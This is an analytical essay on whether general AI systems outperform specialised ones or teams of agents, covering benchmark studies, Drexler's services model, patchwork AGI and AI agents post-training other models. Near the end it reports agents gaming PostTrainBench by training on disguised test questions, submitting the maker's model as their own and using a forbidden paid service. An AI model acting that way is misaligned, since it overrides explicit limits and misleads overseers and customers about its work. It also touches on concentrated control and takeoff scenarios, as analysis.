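Suppose one system predicts whether football matches will go ahead and another advises farmers on watering. The football system can treat drizzle and sunshine alike, since people play in both, but the farming system has to tell them apart. A general system trained on both jobs has to tell them apart too, but it can ignore the difference when the question is about football, so its football predictions are no worse. A general system that incurs zero penalty over the whole mixture of tasks also incurs zero penalty on each task separately, so no specialist can do better on its own task. The football system will do worse than the general one at advising farmers.

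The theorem therefore guarantees only that the general system matches the specialist on the specialist's own task. The general system can do better only if the specialist falls short of the best possible performance, perhaps because the specialist had too little data to learn basic skills that the general system learned elsewhere.

The main assumption is that the general system has enough capacity to represent every distinction that any of its tasks requires. If it doesn't, some loss of performance is unavoidable. Providing that capacity can require a much larger model. Zou and colleagues mention earlier work on translation in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times as large as a model for a single pair.

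Dalla Riva also works out which distinctions a model should drop first if each one has a cost. It is worth keeping a distinction only if

average improvement in prediction > β·h

where β is the price of added complexity and h depends on how evenly the distinction divides the cases. Now suppose that a distinction improves predictions by *g* on one task and is useless on all the others. A specialist in that task should keep it if *g* is more than β·h. A general system that divides its training equally among 100 tasks gets an average improvement of only *g*/100, so it should keep the distinction only if *g* is more than 100 times β·h. Obscure knowledge that matters in a single trade is therefore what a general system is most likely to lack. Making the system larger in effect lowers β, so size can make up for breadth.

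If a model can no longer distinguish between two things, prompting cannot restore that ability, but further training can. A general model that has only been prompted to act as a tax adviser may miss things that a model trained on tax cases would detect.

The theorem concerns the best possible use of what a model can distinguish, but it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find such a model. Dalla Riva's experiments also use only very small models. One of them suggests that a general system may not need much specialist data. Dalla Riva trained a small model on program code and varied how much of the code contained brackets. The model couldn't tell properly nested brackets from scrambled ones if it had seen none in training. When a tenth of the code had brackets, it was almost 60% as sensitive to the difference as when all the code had them.

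### Comparisons between the two

General models outscored specialised ones in *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, microscope images and X-ray patterns. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. The best specialised model scored 29.0%, higher than several of the general models.

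This doesn't show that specialising made the four models worse. All four belong to the Intern family, whereas the general group included the flagship models of the world's richest AI companies. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, training and settings. Anthropic's Claude models, which were in the general group, also declined to answer some biochemistry questions, for example about how viruses interact with their hosts, and the scoring counted these refusals as mistakes. A specialist without such safeguards could win this kind of work simply because it doesn't refuse.

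Zou and colleagues compared Intern-S1-Pro, a general model, with a model that other researchers had trained specifically on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. To control for differences in biological data, they chose a specialist whose underlying data Intern-S1-Pro had also learned from, along with its other training data. Intern-S1-Pro won 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52.45, against 39.24 for the specialist. On predicting how brightly a protein glows, it scored 78.14 and the specialist scored 2.57.

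The gap on the glowing-protein task is so large that the specialist must have largely failed to learn it. That task and enzyme function prediction account for nearly half of the total gap. On the other 19 tasks, the generalist averages about 50 and the specialist about 42. The specialist is still far ahead on some tasks, such as sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scores 63.09 to the generalist's 34.50.

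The biggest confound is size, since Intern-S1-Pro is much larger than the specialist. Another is that its developers had reworded the data into more fluent text. The experiment shows that a very large general model can learn from a small specialist's data and usually outperform it, but a specialist of the same size might have done just as well. Nobody is likely to test this by training a trillion-parameter model on biological sequences alone. That gives general systems a practical advantage, because their developers can spread the cost of a large model over many customers.

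Intern-S1-Pro is the general system in this study, but Han and colleagues count it as one of their four science specialists. Both labels are reasonable, because it handles ordinary text, mathematics and programming but also had far more scientific training than most general models. On the same set of biology tasks, two leading general models of late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 10.2 and 12.0. Their size and generality were not enough, presumably because they had seen little of the kind of data the specialist was trained on.

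*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) covers a case in which the specialised models were larger than most of their competitors. RETFound, a family of models first trained on retinal images, has 303 million parameters. Most of its competitors were first trained on everyday photographs and have between 23 and 87 million. The researchers then trained every model further on each of four diagnostic tasks that use retinal images. RETFound was the most accurate on only one, grading the severity of diabetic eye disease, where it scored 71.15% against 69.61% for a model one-eleventh its size. On the other three tasks, a smaller model first trained on everyday photographs beat it by less than one percentage point.

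These margins are small, and the winner can depend on the measure. On a score that gives each category equal weight, RETFound narrowly loses on diabetic eye disease as well. More importantly, every model in the study had received specialist training on retinal images before the test. The result shows that a specialist model can start from general training with little loss in performance, but not that a general system could read the images without specialist training.

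Neither general nor specialised training is enough for some professional work. Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, gave general and biomedical models 534 questions about critically reading research papers, taken from French medical exams. No model got more than half of them completely right.

### Where narrow systems still win

A specialised system is hardest for a general one to replace when its work doesn't resemble reading and writing. Stockfish, a chess program, examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. A language model that produces at most a few thousand word fragments a second can't search that way, so it is very unlikely to match Stockfish unless it uses a chess program.

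Specialised systems probably still lead in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting in 2026, because the inputs and outputs are huge arrays of numbers that a language model handles badly as text. AlphaFold turns a protein's sequence into the positions of its atoms. Weather models turn measurements from across the globe into a map of the atmosphere some hours later, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model of this kind into daily operation in February 2025.

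These leads could disappear if developers built the necessary parts into general models. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for long series of measurements, such as brain recordings and animal calls. Zou and colleagues report that it scored 88.3 on one such task, while none of the four general models they tested exceeded 17.9. Those four were small or older, but the gap shows how much the right input component can raise a model's score.

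Specialised systems are also cheaper and faster for routine work. In the study by Isztl and colleagues, the best model for detecting diabetic swelling of the retina had 27.6 million parameters and was right 99.24% of the time. A trillion-parameter model is about 36,000 times as large. Even if it never made a mistake, it would be less than one percentage point more accurate, so a clinic with thousands of images to check would have little reason to pay for it.

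This price advantage could shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, a general system that costs 100 times as much as a specialist today would match the specialist's current cost in about 22 months. The gap would take longer to close in practice, because cheaper chips also lower the specialist's cost. Specialists should therefore keep their price advantage longest in work where they already cost almost nothing to run.

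### Equal scores, unequal work

General systems also differ from one another on particular jobs, even when their overall scores are close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

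Two models can get the same total score on such an index but have quite different strengths. A 17-point gap on a company's own tasks matters more to its choice of system than a tie on the index. A general ranking also can't show which specialised systems a general one is about to replace.

None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt. The tasks reflect one organisation's work, and another employer might get a different ranking. Still, Epoch AI's staff resemble a good specialist system in one way, because they know in detail what this work requires.

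### The specialist as a tool

A general system may not need to match a specialist, because it can use one. For example, a language model with access to Stockfish can send it a chess position and report the move it returns, and would then play as well as Stockfish. To use a specialist, the general system has to identify the kind of problem, put it into a form the specialist accepts, and make sensible use of the result.

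Using a tool is harder when the result needs interpreting. Han and colleagues let eleven of the models they tested use web search, and ten of these could also write and run code, for example to measure something in an image. All eleven improved. The best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%, but one weaker model, Qwen3.8 Flash, went from 36.6% to 45.5%. Across all the models, using tools corrected 708 wrong answers and made 250 right answers wrong. In nearly half of those 250 cases, the model had found something with the tool but combined it badly with the evidence in the question.

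None of these tools was a scientific specialist, so the test can't show how much access to one would have added. It does suggest that a general system could waste part of a specialist's advantage by overruling its correct answers. The models often relied on prior assumptions rather than what the image showed, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. In chess, developers could prevent a general system from overruling Stockfish by making it always play Stockfish's move. A general system assisting a doctor would need to judge which cases to hand over and when the specialist had made a mistake, which takes some of the specialist's knowledge.

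### Who keeps the advantage

The chess program Stockfish is free and anyone can run it, so its skill doesn't protect it from a general system, which can use Stockfish to play. This doesn't give one general system an advantage over another, because all of them can use the same program. Any specialist that everyone can use makes every general system stronger at the specialist's task.

The owner of a specialist can, however, keep an advantage by restricting access, for as long as nobody else can build an equally good one. Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, but when it released AlphaFold 3's weights in 2024 it offered them only to academics, for non-commercial use. The biology results suggest that whether others can match a specialist depends largely on data. A developer of general systems could probably catch up if it had the same data, but without it might remain far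 behind, however large its model. A hospital's patient records or a bank's data on past fraud may therefore protect a specialist better than clever design. Selling the specialist's answers weakens this protection, because customers can use them to train a model that imitates it, a technique called distillation.

A company that keeps a specialised system private can also rent a general one. A bank could keep its fraud detector to itself and use a rented model to investigate the alerts, write reports and talk to customers. The bank would then have both kinds of ability, while the general model's developer would have only one. This works well while several developers sell models of similar quality, since the bank can switch if one raises its price or starts to compete with it. If one developer built a far better model than the rest and stopped selling access, the bank would still have the better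 fraud detector but would have to rely on a weaker general model for everything else.

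## Can many specialised systems together match one general system?

Many specialists working together might still outdo a general system that can match or rent any one of them. An online shop can combine one company's translation service with another's fraud checks and a third's delivery planning, though none of these systems could run the shop alone. If such combinations could do everything a general system can, at a similar cost, a lone AGI would have no special advantage over them.

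### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the best-known argument that specialised systems could together match a general one. It describes advanced AI as a set of services, each with a bounded task, instead of a mind. A translation system, for example, takes in a text, returns another text and stops. It may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but it doesn't need long-term plans. Drexler uses the term Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) for a set of services that covers nearly every task, and he expects its abilities to become superhuman.

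The set can grow because developing new services is one of the services. As AI advances, it can automate more human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, so AI should take over those parts one by one. Some services would work out what a customer wants, while others would propose designs, test them and monitor the finished product. Every improvement would make later ones easier, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but the feedback would run through the whole collection of services, so no system would have to modify itself.

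This arrangement also separates building an AI from using it. A translation service doesn't need to contain the systems used for AI research, and its developers can pool the experience of every copy in use. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. He thinks a general agent able to rewrite itself would be harder to build than services that improve AI, so the services should come first. A lone AGI would then arrive in a world that already had superhuman research, engineering and security services, though whether these would have any reason to resist it is a separate question.

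The model does not specify who owns the services. A company that kept all the best services for AI research to itself could still cause a local takeoff.

Drexler returned to the model after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models provided translation, programming and medical answers from one general system. He was somewhat encouraged that developers could easily narrow these models to a task. But he accepted that they weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because one system now had very broad abilities. He also noted that somebody can prompt a language model to play an agent with harmful goals. He still saw no good reason to prefer one powerful agent to a well-organised set of services, but he accepted that dangerous superintelligent agents might emerge easily,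 and perhaps unavoidably.

### General ability from a patchwork

AGI might first appear as a network of AI agents that can together do most kinds of intellectual work, although no single agent can. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this a "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In their example, a coordinating agent has to produce a report on a company's finances. It asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and profit figures, and a third to write code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then writes the report, which none of the agents could have produced alone.

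To work together across a whole economy, specialised agents have to find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to outside tools, may matter as much as the agents' own skills. A better coordinator could suddenly make the network more capable, even if its agents stayed the same. A network might also work without a central coordinator if its agents bought skills from one another.

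The economic argument for a patchwork depends on narrower systems being cheaper, an advantage that falling costs may erode. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a specialised model may still be slightly cheaper, but a slight saving might not cover the cost of finding, connecting and checking many suppliers. They accept that if agents remain expensive to deploy, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to appear.

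It would also be hard to tell when a patchwork AGI had arrived, since there would be no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve, over a wide enough range of subjects. They don't claim that today's networks meet this standard.

The hypothesis depends on individual agents having large gaps in their abilities long enough for a network to fill them first. Tomašev and colleagues mention that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Two months later, the leading model was well past that limit by METR's measure. If single systems keep filling their own gaps this quickly, one of them might become general before any network does.

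### Would somebody build a general agent anyway?

Even with a complete set of specialised services, customers would have to divide up each job, choose the services and check that the results fit together. A general agent that did all of this from one instruction would save them that work, so somebody would have a reason to build it. If researchers found one learning method that worked for almost everything, they might build the general system before the specialised services existed.

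A defender of CAIS can answer that specialised services would already have captured most of the profit, leaving less for a general agent. But events so far support the critics, because general models came first and most of today's specialised products are narrowed versions of them.

Another objection is that specialists may amount to a single agent if they coordinate well enough. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to corporations, which can have different aims from the people in them. Drexler argues that a system of competing services need not pursue any overall goal, even if each service pursues its own. Both can be right about different arrangements. The online shop's three suppliers share little beyond a customer, whereas a thousand agents that take all their instructions from one planner are much closer to a single system.

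Closer coordination would make a population of specialists more capable, but it would also give more power to whoever or whatever coordinates it. This is a dilemma for anyone who hopes that specialists will keep an AGI in check, because the population could match the AGI and still end up under one decision-maker.

### What agents lose by passing messages

Coordination also has costs, because agents that share a job have to explain things to one another. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use information theory to argue that a single agent has a basic advantage here. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that members of a team write after reading *C*. Then

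I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a file cannot reveal more about the answer than the file does.

Suppose one agent reads the file and sends a summary to a second agent, which answers the question. An agent with the whole file could write the same summary and answer from it in the same way. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher than the second agent's, and it may be lower if the summary left out something useful.

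In practice, a model may fail to use all the text it is given, especially if the text is long or confusing. A team that filters the text could then do better. The proof also assumes that the single agent can see everything the team can. For example, a payment might look suspicious only when someone compares the sender's bank records with the receiver's. Two specialised systems, one at each bank, could detect the fraud by exchanging short messages. A far more capable general system with neither set of records could not, and the inequality would not apply.

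Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Using models from three families, they compared a single agent with five kinds of team, all under the same total limit on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, in which agents debated the answer, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best kind of team 42.3%. Teams did better than the single agent with only 100 tokens, but neither could do much useful reasoning within that limit.

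The researchers also tested one of the models on text in which they had replaced some of the tokens with random ones. The single agent stayed ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but at 70% a team that worked through the problem in steps was clearly better. This fits the idea that teams help when a single agent can't make good use of its information.

The two approaches seem to have different strengths. In 1,175 attempts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at the harder set of questions, only the single agent was right 124 times, only the step-by-step team was right 72 times, and both were right 265 times. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, which helped it find some answers that the single agent missed but also led it away from the question more often. Choosing the correct answer whenever either approach found it would have given 461 right answers,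 compared with 389 for the single agent.

### When a larger team beats a stronger agent

With a fixed computing budget, a developer can either let one agent think for longer or run more agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) works out when running more agents is better for yes-or-no questions. It measures performance by an agent's edge over guessing. An agent that is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% has an edge of 0.2. For a single agent with a computing budget *x*, a small edge grows in proportion to x^β. The larger β is, the more the agent gains from extra thinking.

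The team works like a hierarchy of committees. Agents vote in groups of *b*, each group sends its majority verdict up to the next level, and the groups there vote again. A hierarchy is necessary because a model can read only a limited number of messages at once. Each level multiplies a small edge by

α = γ·(ρ + (1 − ρ)·m)

Here γ is the reliability of the messages, with 1 meaning that nothing is lost. The correlation ρ measures how much the agents tend to make the same mistakes. The number *m* is the improvement from a vote among agents whose mistakes are independent. It is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five.

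If α is 1 or less, adding levels pushes the team towards random guessing. If α is greater than 1, the edge of a team of *N* agents grows roughly as N^s, where

s = log α / log b

The team gains more than a single agent from a growing budget only if *s* is greater than β and the budget is large enough to cover the messages.

In this example, each group has five agents, γ is 0.9, β is 0.2, and only how many mistakes the agents share varies. Ten times the budget would multiply a single agent's edge by 1.58.

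| Shared mistakes (ρ) | Gain per level (α) | Exponent (s) | Team's edge after ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | × 2.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.45 | 0.23 | × 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.16 | × 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | below 0 | shrinks |

The team gains more than the single agent in the first two rows. At a correlation of 0.5, the team still improves as it grows, but spending the money on one agent would improve results faster. At 0.9, extra levels make the team worse, because the vote corrects too few mistakes to make up for the information lost in messages.

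Liu and colleagues also prove that *s* can never exceed one half in this kind of team. Even with perfect messages and independent mistakes, a tenfold increase in budget multiplies a small edge by at most about 3.2. If β for a single agent is at least one half, a voting team can't gain on it by growing. The team's accuracy also levels off below 100% unless the messages lose no information.

Shared mistakes are the most relevant factor in a contest between one AGI and a varied population. Copies of one AI system are likely to make many of the same mistakes, while specialists with different designs and data should have fewer in common. In Liu and colleagues' model, a varied population therefore does better than an equally large fleet of copies. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because developers train many AI systems on similar internet text. Liu and colleagues checked their formulas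 only in simulations that followed the model's assumptions. The agents in the model also vote on the same question, whereas specialists would usually divide a job into different parts.

### Tests on practical work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison on practical work. Researchers at Google and MIT tested nine models on six kinds of work, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and their answers were just joined together. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, discussed the problem among themselves, or did both. The single agent and the teams could take the same total number of steps.

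| Work | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |

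Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. Making an object in Minecraft doesn't divide this way, because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and made the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, which used up steps without helping.

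On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but this average combines very different results in finance and Minecraft. The "best team" column overstates the teams' performance, because the researchers could identify the best design only after trying all four. They used only 20 problems per setting for the command-line and software tasks, so differences of 2% could easily be chance.

Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Office tasks are an exception, and their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on data it was not fitted to. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also already more than a year old. If the tendency holds, teams of copies will become less useful for any given task as models improve. But people will also give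 better models harder tasks, and single agents may again succeed less than 45% of the time on those.

In the same study, teams also needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined how this cost changes as a team grows. In its tests on building applications, token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that size the total cost grew faster than the number of agents. This measure covers only cost, so a larger team could still be worth the money if it produced a better application.

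A harder test of dividing work is writing a program and proving that it does what it should. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) compared separate attempts by single agents with a team that split each proof into smaller goals. The single agents solved more problems with three of the four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 (74.1% to the team's 66.7%). The team did better only with Gemini 3 Pro (57.7% to 55.6%). Teams could take up to twice as many turns in total, so a shortage of turns probably doesn't explain their losses.

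Gloeckle and colleagues also tested a team that combined GPT-5, a general model, with Goedel Prover, a specialist trained to write formal proofs. This team solved 40.7% of the problems, while a team that used only GPT-5 solved 57.7% with a quarter as many agents. Goedel Prover may be poorly suited to proofs about programs, so the result is weak evidence against specialists in general, but it does show that adding one can make a team worse.

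The team had more success on a few large problems. On complicated sorting programs, it kept making progress over hundreds of calls to the model, partly because it could keep the finished parts of a proof when another part failed. The researchers describe this evidence as anecdotal, but it suggests dividing the work may help when a job is too long for one agent to keep track of.

### Gaps between services

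A collection of services can also fail because nobody built the one that a job requires. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave the same model three ways to operate business software: a fixed menu of tools, a web browser, and a terminal where it could write its own commands. They didn't compare single agents with teams, but the menu resembles a set of narrow services.

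On ServiceNow, a program for managing company IT, the menu had 83 tools. Agents that used it completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of the tasks, depending on the model, while agents with a terminal completed between 73.6% and 79.1%. Many tasks needed an action that none of the 83 tools could perform. On another program, agents did much better with just seven tools, because those seven could handle any type of record. Replacing the fixed menu with one flexible tool also closed most of the gap. A set of services that covers a long list of common tasks still won't match a general system if real jobs often need something outside that list.

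Drexler would answer that a complete set includes a service for building whatever is missing. The terminal agents did this on a small scale. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4.6 save notes and scripts for later use, its success rate on ServiceNow rose by 3.4 percentage points and its cost per task fell by 44%. But a general model wrote those notes and scripts, so the result also supports the case for having one.

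Choosing between services can be as hard as building them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks with the terminal but not the browser, and 51 with the browser but not the terminal. Always choosing the right one would have given a success rate of 89.1%. When the model had both and chose for itself, it reached 72.1%, slightly less than with either alone. It often used the browser for jobs that the terminal could do in a few steps. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 83.0% with both, compared with 79.1% with the terminal alone.

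A target of 89.1% is somewhat too high, because a perfect chooser would also benefit from every lucky run. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that the usefulness of a collection of specialists is limited by the system that assigns the work. That system has to understand many kinds of job well enough to determine which specialist should do each one, so a population of specialists may need a general system as its coordinator, though its members could rent one from any of several developers.

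### Copies of one model and independent specialists

Almost all the teams in these experiments are copies of one model, working for one owner with the same information. The experiments therefore show what a general system gains or loses by dividing its work among copies of itself, but much less about how it would perform against independent specialists, which might have their own data, training and aims.

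Using specialists from different companies could make a team better or worse than the tests suggest. These specialists should share fewer mistakes, and they may have information that no copy of a general model has. But a company might refuse to share its data, exaggerate what its system can do, or supply a system that favours the company's interests, so others would have to spend time and money checking its work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model can communicate very quickly and are less likely to have conflicting aims.

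A general system can also copy any effective way of organising a team. If three agents analyse a company's finances better than one, the general system's developer can run three instances and get the same benefit. The large gains in financial analysis therefore don't give a population of specialists any advantage over an AGI. The specialists' advantages have to come from things an AGI can't get by running more copies, such as private records, laboratory equipment, legal permission to treat patients, or other people's computer chips.

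AI research could favour either many specialised systems or one general system. Much of the work can be divided, since separate agents can test many training methods at once, but somebody has to combine the results into one successful model. The leading companies also keep much of their research secret, so even a brilliant specialist at another firm can't help improve their training runs, while a company's own general system can read everything. If that secrecy continues, Drexler's picture of improvement across a population of services may describe progress within each company better than progress between companies.

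## Can one AI improve how other AIs reason, and not only their hardware?

A general system might gain more influence by improving other people's AI systems than by competing with them. If a bank's fraud detector and a rival company's coding agent both depended on one AGI to get better, the AGI's owner would have something valuable to sell, and the customers would have a reason not to oppose it. The value of this service depends on what the AGI can improve. Anyone with enough money can already buy faster chips, but a way to make a system reason better would be much harder to find elsewhere.

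### Ways to strengthen another AI

| Improvement | What changes | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More or better chips | How fast the system runs, or how many copies run | None directly, but the system can think for longer |
| Faster code on the same chips | How long each calculation takes | None directly, but the system can think for longer |
| A better harness | The instructions, tools and memory around the model | The system approaches tasks differently, with the same weights |
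| Better training data and post-training | The model's weights | The model acquires new habits and skills |
| A new learning method | How models learn in the first place | Possibly large, for every model trained with it |

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant or agent. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists its main methods, which are training on examples of good work (supervised fine-tuning), training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

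Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known case of an AI making other AI more efficient. It used language models to propose changes to a program, scored each new version automatically and built further changes on the best ones. One of its discoveries sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. That calculation was a small part of the work, so total training time fell by only 1%, or about a day in a four-month run. Another discovery freed about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, but neither gave Gemini new knowledge or abilities.

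The same kind of search could look for better learning methods, as long as a program can score them, but AI agents were not yet good at this in 2025. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had already achieved.

Efficiency and reasoning are hard to separate, because a modern model can use extra computing power to think for longer. Lambert shows OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose with the computing power used in training and with the computing power used to answer, and each doubling helped by roughly the same amount. Code that halves the cost of running a model therefore lets it do twice as much thinking for the same money, so it seems to users to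 reason better even though its weights haven't changed.

### Can a generalist teach a specialist?

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that a general system could do much to improve a specialised one's reasoning. A specialist's reasoning is fitted to its task, so advice about weighing evidence or planning a project would not help Stockfish. If so, only gains in speed carry over from one system to another, and people who know each specialty have to find every other improvement. Hanson's argument that ability comes from thousands of separate modules supports this view.

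The chess program Stockfish improved through an idea from outside chess. In 2020 its developers gave it a small neural network for judging positions, using a design from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it became considerably stronger. Applying such a method requires knowing how to train a network and measure the result, but not playing chess better than the program. Post-training methods have spread even further, with the same few improving language models from many companies at programming, mathematics and giving medical advice. Most products sold as specialised AI are general models adapted to a narrower use, so a better post-training method could improve nearly all of them.

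The sceptic is probably right that an improvement in how language models check their work wouldn't help a weather model. A general system would have to do original research on weather models to improve them, and the experiments below don't test that.

### Ten hours to train a model

Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to test whether an AI agent can do post-training without human help. The agent gets a base model, a target test, one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and ten hours. It starts without any code, but it can search the web, collect training data and choose any method. It may not train on the test's own questions, change the scoring or submit a different model. The benchmark covers all 28 combinations of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests.

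In March 2026 the best agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares its percentage scores, averaged over the four base models, with those of the untouched models, the same models with worked examples in the prompt, and the makers' own post-trained versions.

| Test | Untouched | With worked examples | Trained by best agent | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
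| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Much of the threefold increase in the average score came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untouched models got 8.5% on the science test, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, because they often failed to give an answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which show a model what an answer should look like, raised the average by 10.6 points without any training. The best agent raised it by 15.7 points, so about two thirds of its gain was available from a better prompt.

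Function calling, which means writing a command that another program can run, is an exception. Training helped a great deal, even though worked examples hardly did. The agent did teach the models something there, although it was mostly how to put the right values in exactly the right places.

The benchmark weights each test by

weight ∝ 1 / (makers' score − untouched score)

so a test counts for more if the makers gained less on it. By this rule function calling has the smallest weight, about 7%, and competition mathematics the largest, about 23%. Even so, function calling contributed about 5.5 of the 15.7 points and competition mathematics only about 0.7.

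Of these tests, competition mathematics best measures reasoning, since each problem needs many correct steps in a row. After ten hours of training by the best agent, the models scored no higher on it than the base models did when shown a few worked examples. The versions post-trained by the models' developers reached 29.2%, so the base models could have learned far more than they did from the agent. But developers have teams of experts and use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training, so the comparison favours them.

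AI agents sometimes improved a model more than its developer had. One raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and another raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. Google was trying to make a model that was good at everything, while the agent was optimising for a single test. That makes the agent's result less impressive as research, but it is still useful to a company that wants a cheap model for a single job.

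Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, sometimes after disguising them as their own examples. One submitted the maker's finished model as its own work, and another used a paid service despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was never flagged. If the automatic judge caught cheating in a run, that run counted as no improvement. A customer who paid an AI to improve their system would need a similar check, because a higher test score might not mean the system was better.

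### Later scores

The ICML conference version of *PostTrainBench* reported a score of 27.9% for the best agent. In July 2026 the benchmark's team released version 1.1, which made cheating harder. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the official version 1.1 results as 27.2% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

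Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, just by fixing format and instruction-following. They thought going further would probably require reinforcement learning, a stronger model to learn from, or a new method. The summer's best agents were just past that 30% level.

Newer agents have also begun to make progress on competition mathematics. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that training by three of them raised SmolLM3-3B's score on the mathematics test to between 15.0% and 18.9%, compared with 26.7% for the maker's version. The test has only 30 problems, so the agents' versions got four to six right and the maker's got eight. On the weighted average, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about four fifths of the gap to the maker's 44.8%.

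Part of the progress in mathematics may come from distillation from a stronger model. The rules allow this if the stronger model runs on the agent's own machine. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in 10 of its 28 runs, including some on the harder tests, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Distillation does improve the weaker model, but only by teaching it reasoning that the stronger model already had.

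### Good technicians, reluctant strategists

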